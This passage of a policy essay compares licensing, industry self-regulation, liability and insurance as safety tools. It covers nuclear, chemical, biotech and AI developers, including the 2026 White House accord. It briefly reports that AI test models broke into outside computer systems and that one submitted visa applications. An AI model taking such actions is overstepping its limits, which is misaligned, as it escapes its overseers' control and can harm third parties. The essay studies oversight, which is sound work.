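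If competition squeezes profits, it could therefore make weaker airlines less safe. But Rose measured profit, not competition, and a later study suggests that the link between profit and safety is more complicated. According to Brigham Young University, its researcher Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that an accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. So accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal. One explanation is that a small saving matters most to managers who have almost reached their goal, much as a small advantage matters most in a close race. Rose's method could not have detected this pattern, because it assumed that extra profit always moves accident rates in the same direction.

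The nuclear evidence is a more direct test of competition. From the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the rest over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all reactors equally.

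Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved under the new owners, although critics had feared they would cut corners. The reactors that changed hands had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman also cites research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that found output rose by 10 percentage points, which could have created more chances for something to go wrong.

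Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns became more expensive for the owners. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so in a competitive market its owner loses a large profit each day it is offline. A utility whose regulated price covered its costs lost less when a reactor shut down.

The improvement is now in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as problems with the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal with *Comment*. They disagree about whether competition improved safety. Neither side found that it made safety worse, though the data are too sparse to rule out a modest decline.

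### Why the results differ

The pattern depends partly on whether customers can judge safety or quality, who pays when something fails, and whether an outside inspector is already present.

| Market | Can customers judge quality? | Who pays for failure? | Outside inspector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, after publication | Scientists who use or redo the work | No licensing authority | Promising structures were rushed and worse |
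| Emissions tests | They want a pass, accurate or not | People who breathe the air | State auditors | More rivals, more lenient tests |
| Airlines | Hardly | Passengers, and partly the airline | Federal safety regulator | No rise in accident risk after deregulation |
| Nuclear plants | Hardly | The owner for a shutdown, mostly the public for a catastrophe | Federal regulator that can shut a plant | No measurable decline in safety |

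Competition usually improves the qualities that customers want and can see. New York's drivers wanted a pass, so competition led to more passes. Airline passengers want safety but can't easily compare it. Savage, in a chapter on airline competition, calls safety arguably the most important quality of air travel but says it "rarely figures" in open rivalry between airlines. A regulator could not have relied on customers to punish an unsafe firm in either market.

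Who pays for failure matters more in the nuclear case. A reactor's owner loses money as soon as a fault shuts the plant, which gives the owner a financial reason to prevent everyday faults. That reason is weaker for a catastrophe, because the law limits how much the owner would have to pay. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of smaller events. But an owner could in principle get better at avoiding shutdowns while neglecting the risk of a rare accident that would mainly harm other people.

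The owner's incentive also comes partly from the regulator. Hausman stresses that the explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because the owner then loses income from a safety problem even when nothing has broken. These plants were licensed both before and after the sales. The study, like the evidence on airlines, is therefore evidence that competition can be compatible with safety under a licence, but it cannot show how the same companies would have behaved without one.

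Some evidence suggests that the inspector's thoroughness matters too. In *Uranium Triangle* (2022), Benson found that reactors that went through a longer review before receiving an operating licence went on to have fewer reportable safety events. This correlation held after many adjustments, but other factors may have both lengthened the reviews and affected safety. The New York garages show that holding a licence is not enough if the test is easy to fake.

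The kind of competition also differs. Airlines and power companies compete continually, and one that does badly this year can recover the next. Only the biologists were in a race where finishing first brought a lasting advantage, and their hurrying was unlikely to kill anyone. Boeing's competition with Airbus is closer to a race with lives at stake. The safety record of airlines and reactors is therefore weak evidence that a race would be harmless, even under a good regulator.

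Firms that expect little future profit may need the closest oversight. Hausman warns that the nuclear result may not hold for a plant about to close, because an owner who expects no more profits may skip repairs. Rose similarly suggests that the aviation regulator could use the link between profits and accidents to decide where to send its inspectors.

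## When an industry's own rules hold and when they fail

Firms that know competition makes them careless could agree among themselves to be careful, without a licensing authority. They often have a selfish reason to do so, because the public tends to blame the whole industry after a serious accident. An industry's engineers also understand its technology better than officials do, and they can change a rule without waiting for a legislature. However, it is hard to get competing firms to obey the rules.

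### What self-governance needs

An industry that wants its own rules to hold has to arrange four things:

1. A shared standard. The firms must agree on what counts as safe, in terms precise enough for someone else to check.
2. Inspection by someone with knowledge. If nobody qualified looks, a firm can sign up to the standard and skip the expensive parts.
3. A penalty that hurts. Ignoring the inspector has to cost a firm more than it gains by cutting corners.
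4. A reason not to leave. Otherwise a firm that faces a penalty can resign, and a careless firm need never join.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three problems that industry self-regulation has to overcome. The first is adverse selection, in which the worst firms may be the most eager to join because membership makes them look like everyone else. The second is moral hazard, in which a member may make less effort once the industry's reputation protects it. The third is free riding, in which a firm stays outside and still benefits from what the members pay for. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that even an association's lobbying helps firms that never joined.

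Penalties are especially hard to arrange, because antitrust law often stops competitors from punishing one another. A race adds to the difficulty because a penalty has to outweigh the better chance of winning that a firm gets by being careless, whereas in an ordinary market it only has to exceed what the firm saves.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry launched its safety programme, Responsible Care, in Canada in 1985, a year after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme and made it a condition of membership.

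*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry association's standard with six codes covering more than a hundred management practices, for which each firm set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm but never had.

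To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used a federal register in which plants report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and counted a plant as dirty only if it emitted more than predicted.

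Firms that joined were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they polluted more for their size and branch of the industry. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That comparison can measure the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed improvement.

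The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have looked like heavy polluters at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Lenox said the industry's progress came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

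The industry then tried to fix the weakest part of the programme by requiring every member, from 2005, to have an outside body certify its plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

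King was more hopeful in an essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, crediting the reforms with a positive effect and citing research which found that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it can hardly have measured the effect of certification. The results may have been disappointing because a certifier can only check a plant against the standard. If the standard covers how a firm manages its pollution and not how much it emits, a plant can pass without becoming any cleaner.

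### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities built a much stronger system. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 threatened all of them, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the institute, refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could close the rest.

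In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and described how it worked. INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about twenty people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the utility under review. INPO matched the industry's salaries so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators did.

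INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and most of the others got a 2. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," Michael Morris, who ran a utility that owned dozens of power plants, told Claims Journal (2010). He said he always knew what was happening at the utility's nuclear reactors but was less sure about some of its coal units.

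Because of two outside bodies, utilities risked more than this embarrassment. One was Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-owned company that insures their plants against damage and lost output. It charged lower premiums for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have lost its cover. As of 2011, no utility had left.

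The other was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal authority that licenses reactors. INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported trouble at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough about it, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. This case gave INPO its reputation for power, but INPO had pressed the company for more than two years without fixing the plant before the NRC closed it.

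In the year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 percent for three years, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, which left no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some of INPO's inspections lacked rigour and that the industry pays for them.

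The utilities also had less to lose by cooperating than most competitors do. King and Lenox note that there were few of them and that regulation limited competition between them, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers. Safety saved them money, too. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

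Newer companies have been slower to join. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these firms have never run a plant, so they have not yet seen the savings. They also have valuable designs to protect. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place said INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements with some of them. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join as a full member, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

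The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's checks are "way more intrusive" than the NRC's. Even if he is right, that doesn't show the NRC can safely inspect less, since plants take INPO's warnings seriously partly because a regulator is ready to act on them.

### Recombinant DNA

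Molecular biologists restrained themselves before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments.

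The pause appears to have held until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do yet.

Asilomar produced a standard, but it had no inspectors or penalties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, supplied both in June 1976. It set four levels of laboratory containment, required each institution to have a safety committee, and required advance approval for some experiments. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants, so for most academic biologists the rules worked much like a licence, although no law forbade the research.

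Scientists followed the rules even when they were racing competitors. In 1978 a Harvard team was competing to clone the gene for human insulin, and the rules required stricter containment than it had at home, so it took the experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. The NIH also used its power over funding. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost research grants because he tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients abroad without permission in 1980.

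The NIH's rules bound private companies only if they took federal money. Congress considered bills to cover the rest in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so their compliance remained voluntary. This arrangement was never severely tested, because experiments soon suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Asilomar therefore shows that researchers can agree to a short pause, but not that companies would keep to a long one when a lot of money was at stake.

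### Why two of the three worked better

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Recombinant DNA from 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Management practices, with each firm choosing its targets | Detailed objectives for running a plant | A containment level for each type of experiment |
| Inspection | Firms assessed themselves | Experts from INPO and other utilities | Local committees, and the NIH for some experiments |
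| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Shame, higher premiums and a report to the NRC | Loss of grants |
| Cost of leaving | A worse public image | Probable loss of insurance | Loss of grants |

INPO and the DNA rules both relied on a non-competitor for their strongest penalty. King and Lenox concluded from their study that an industry programme may need "informed outsiders" who can punish, and they repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The National Commission similarly thought self-policing could supplement government but never replace it.

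American investment banking is an example of self-regulation failing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the industry's regulator, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. By 2008 several had badly misjudged their exposure to the housing market, and the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The banks had expert staff and a great deal to lose, but no outsider was using the regulator's power to check their work.

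### What AI developers promised

AI companies began with public promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

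Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for guarding model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that scored zero broke its promise or protects its weights well and keeps the details secret.

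At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more demanding commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangers it will test for and how it will respond. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would have scored 52 percent, so the companies could have improved a lot just by learning from each other, as nuclear utilities do through INPO. The scores measure the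 documents, not the companies' conduct, which could be better or worse.

Companies have also been late with promised disclosures. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until some weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental, and without an agreed definition of a release, nobody could settle whether the company had broken its promise.

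### Frameworks that depend on rivals

The frameworks of the three leading developers have all contained a clause about competitors. OpenAI added one in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

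Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause from October 2024. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because some precautions do little good unless the whole field takes them.

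Developers changed other parts of their frameworks too. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracked most closely. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that required stronger security, Anthropic narrowed that requirement to exclude sophisticated insiders. Google, by contrast, expanded its framework in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its list of dangers and extending its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

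The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version. The earlier versions had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. The new one separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a promise to delay mainly for when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

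Anthropic explained that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. A firm in the race was therefore making the third step in the argument for licensing, that firms cannot bind themselves. The promise to delay only when ahead also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A company that ruins itself by keeping a promise may do little for safety if reckless rivals take its place. But in Gan's model, a lone pause still lowers the risk, though far less than a common rule would.

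Clauses like these also let one careless developer loosen everyone's rules. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little to the existing danger, but the additions accumulate. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival has crossed the line. An outside inspector could at least stop a company from calling a rival reckless whenever that was convenient.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) accuses each of the three leading developers of having "walked back or worked around" its commitments. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, and it treats every revision as a retreat, though a company may have learned that an old rule was badly designed. Companies still hold back models by choice. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But the frameworks cannot guarantee that a company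 will do the same when the delay is longer or a rival is closer.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

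- controls on its models during training and use, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor to check them again
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models being tested had broken into outside computer systems, and the signatories also agreed to prevent such break-ins.

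Trump told reporters that the top tech firms that signed an accord on AI development "understand that they have to self-police", and he called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised them before. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

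In October Trump appointed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, helps lead it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first public action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned system through which developers would alert the government to hacks and other failures. At its 15 October meeting, the task force adopted its charter but discussed no new laws or rules. It has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology.

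The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on these dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
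| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord specifies what kinds of control a company must have, much as Responsible Care did, but not how much risk is acceptable, so it does not yet provide a shared standard. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. If each company instead writes its own standards by the end of January, an auditor will be able to check only whether a company follows its own rules.

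The outside audits are the accord's main advance on the earlier promises. Responsible Care took about fifteen years to require an outside check, while the AI companies have agreed to one from the start. But each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, just as New York's garages were lenient with their customers' cars. The auditor will report to a committee of the company's board, whereas INPO passes its most serious findings to a regulator. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. ARI argues that there is no independent private market for this work yet and that the government will have to do the audits at first.

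The accord sets no penalty for failing an audit. The government can apply pressure in other ways. According to ARI, in June 2026 it effectively restricted the release of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. That gives the companies some reason to take the task force seriously. But a company cannot predict whether failing an audit would lead to similar action, and Trump promised on the day he signed the accord to "never stifle" the technology's growth.

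A company would also lose little by leaving. No insurer or licensing authority has made membership a condition of doing business, so a company that left would mainly face bad publicity and the president's displeasure. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign and can still develop models. The pressure to leave could also be far stronger than it was for INPO's members. Those utilities could all prosper together, but on the day of the signing Trump described AI as a race with China in which there would be no "second place".

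## Liability and insurance as alternatives to a licence

The AI companies' promises lack a dependable penalty, and liability could supply one. A developer could release a product without first getting permission, but if the product hurt someone, a court could order the developer to pay. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to add precautions as long as each extra dollar spent on them saves more than a dollar in expected damages.

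Liability has several advantages over a licence. Officials don't need to know in advance which products are dangerous or which precautions work. The developer, which usually knows its product best, judges the risks and chooses the precautions, and can revise both as it learns. Harmless products reach the public without waiting for approval, so no authority can keep a useful one off the market by mistake. A firm with an unusually dangerous product has a reason to take extra care, even if the authorities have not noticed the danger. Courts examine only the cases in which something went wrong, whereas a licensing authority has to examine every applicant.

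### Shavell's four questions

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with safety regulation on four points:

| Question | Liability works better if | Regulation works better if |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The firm does | The authority does |
| Can the firm pay? | It can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed its assets |
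| Will victims sue? | They can tell who hurt them | The harm is widely spread or hard to trace |
| Which costs less to run? | Accidents are few, so courts have little to do | Lawsuits would cost more than inspections |

Shavell concluded that governments had mostly been right to leave ordinary accidents to the courts and to regulate major health and environmental hazards directly. Steamboat explosions belonged with the major hazards, because victims seldom sued and the typical owner could not have paid the damages.

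*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts the argument in mathematical form. A firm spends x on care, and this lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h

If the firm has assets y, and victims sue with probability q, the firm instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm takes too little care if some victims fail to sue or if the harm exceeds its assets.

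Regulation avoids both problems, because a firm has to meet the standard before it can start. But the regulator in Shavell's model can't tell which firms are more dangerous, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

An invented example shows why a mixture often works best. In an accident, nine firms in ten would do $36 million of harm and the tenth would do $676 million. A firm that spends $x million on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x). Every firm can afford to pay for the harm, but victims sue only one time in four.

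| Rule | Safer firms spend | Dangerous firms spend | Average cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $2 million | $12 million | $19 million |
| Standard alone | $9 million | $9 million | $19 million |
| Liability and a lower standard | $5 million | $12 million | $16.3 million |
| Ideal care | $5 million | $25 million | $15 million |

When a regulator combines a safety standard with liability, the standard brings the safer firms up to the right level of care, and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms go beyond it. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability. But if victims rarely sue or firms have few assets, the threat is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing.

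Liability can also discourage useful activity. Courts make mistakes, so a careful firm can't be sure that it will escape a ruinous judgment. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that firms that meet a safety standard set in advance should sometimes face smaller penalties, or no lawsuits at all. The drawback is that full protection would let the dangerous firms in the example cut their spending from $12 million to $5 million.

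### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $200 billion is developing a technology with a 1 percent chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm. A precaution costing $3 billion would cut that chance to 0.5 percent.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
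| Expected damages the company pays | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The precaution would cost $3 billion and save society $5 billion, but it would save the company only $1 billion, so the company would not take it. The company would have to be worth more than $600 billion before the precaution paid for itself, and even that assumes the victims are certain to win in court. If they had only an even chance, a company that could pay the whole $1,000 billion would save just $2.5 billion, so it would not take the precaution either.

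A race makes the precaution more expensive for the company. Suppose the precaution also delays the product, lowering the company's chance of winning a $100 billion prize by five percentage points. This costs the company another $5 billion on average, for a total of $8 billion. Even a company that could pay for all the harm, and was certain it would have to, would refuse the precaution, because it would save only $5 billion in damages. The precaution is still worth taking for society, because a rival wins the prize instead, provided that the delay does the public little harm and the rival is no more dangerous.

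In a race, making companies pay for all the harm they do may not be enough to get them to take the precaution. If every competitor had to take it, none would fall behind, and the cost to each would return to $3 billion. A company able to pay for the full harm would then take the precaution willingly, but the one worth $200 billion would still save only $1 billion, which is less than the precaution costs.

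### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power has had a special liability system since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act limits what reactor owners can owe the public after an accident and makes sure that money is available up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the cover for a large reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
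|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurer | $500 million per site |
| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, equally | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, or about $750 million |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident that exhausts the private insurance, and never more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. If the harm exceeds the total of both layers, Congress decides whether to provide more. In return for the cap, the owner of the damaged reactor accepts all liability to the public and gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In 2024 Congress extended the system by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The deadline affects only new reactors, since existing ones keep their protection for as long as they operate.

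Insurers paid quickly under this system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. No accident has yet reached the shared layer.

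Critics call the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused the public more than $90 billion in damage. The Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion. The American Nuclear Society defends the act, and its *Position Statement #54* says the act has benefited the public "at minimal cost to the taxpayer".

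Taxpayers have not had to cover damage from a commercial reactor accident, but a guarantee has value even if nobody has used it. Its value depends on the odds of a disaster, which nobody knows well. If a reactor had one chance in 100,000 each year of doing $90 billion of harm, the damage above a $16.3 billion cap would average about $0.7 million a year. At one chance in 10,000, it would average about $7 million. By comparison, private insurance for a site with one reactor cost about $1.1 million in 2025. Even without the cap, owners would not bear this whole cost, because many would go bankrupt first.

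The subsidy is more obvious for reactors below 100 megawatts. Their operators need at most $74 million of private cover, and the federal government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million.

The shared layer is better at compensating victims than at preventing accidents, because after a disaster a careful owner would pay as much per reactor as the owner that caused it. The act also does not replace a licence, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor as well as requiring the insurance. Since the Three Mile Island accident, the commission has also made owners carry $1.06 billion of cover per site for cleaning up their own plants.

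### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect a firm, charge more for bad practices or refuse to insure it. But an insured firm has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when the insurer's efforts outweigh this loss of care. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

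Insurers do most to reduce harm under these conditions:

- The law says clearly who must pay, preferably without proof of fault. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help a firm avoid blame. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who bury damaging information.
- There are a few large policies instead of many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
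- The insurer specialises in the industry. It does better still if it is a mutual, meaning that the firms it insures own it.
- The insurer has few competitors. If it pays for safety research, a rival can use the results and undercut its prices.
- Harm follows soon after the mistake. Asbestos claims arrived decades after workers breathed the dust, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.

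Nuclear insurance meets most of these conditions. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the private layer of Price-Anderson cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of operation, while a government report had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

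American Nuclear Insurers was already covering the nuclear industry when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. In 1975 Congress had added a shared layer of insurance, under which all reactor operators would contribute if the damage from one accident exceeded the operator's own cover. This gave every utility a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, but they did not police each other effectively until after the accident. The utilities' mutual insurer then tied its cover to INPO, the industry's inspection institute.

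Insurers are also poor at pricing dangers they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout points out that governments had not foreseen the attacks either.

Existing insurance policies leave most catastrophic AI risks uninsured. Trout doubts that the market will change this by itself and proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The developers could not use insurers they own individually, but they could form a mutual. If they failed to form one, the government could make insurers pool the risk.

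Such a rule would come close to a licence, because a developer that could not get insurance could not lawfully operate. An insurer would decide who could operate, instead of a public authority. If the insurer were a mutual, the developers would own it. Trout hopes joint ownership would lead them to share safety research and restrain one another, but it could also make the insurer reluctant to refuse cover to one of its owners.

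### How much harm an AI developer could pay for

Trout found, unexpectedly, that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, was not the main problem among the major AI developers. The test was whether each could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could have paid. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Many smaller developers, such as Mistral and Cohere, probably could not have paid.

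Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more. A start-up that is losing money may fear falling behind much more than a lawsuit over a disaster that will probably never happen. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to pay for accidents.

This finding is compatible with the example of the company worth $200 billion, because the two concern different sizes of harm. The table shows how much of the harm a company could pay for, and so how much of it liability can make the company take into account:

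| Size of harm | Company worth $10 billion | Company worth $200 billion | Company worth $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| $200 billion | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| $1,000 billion | 1% | 20% | 100% |

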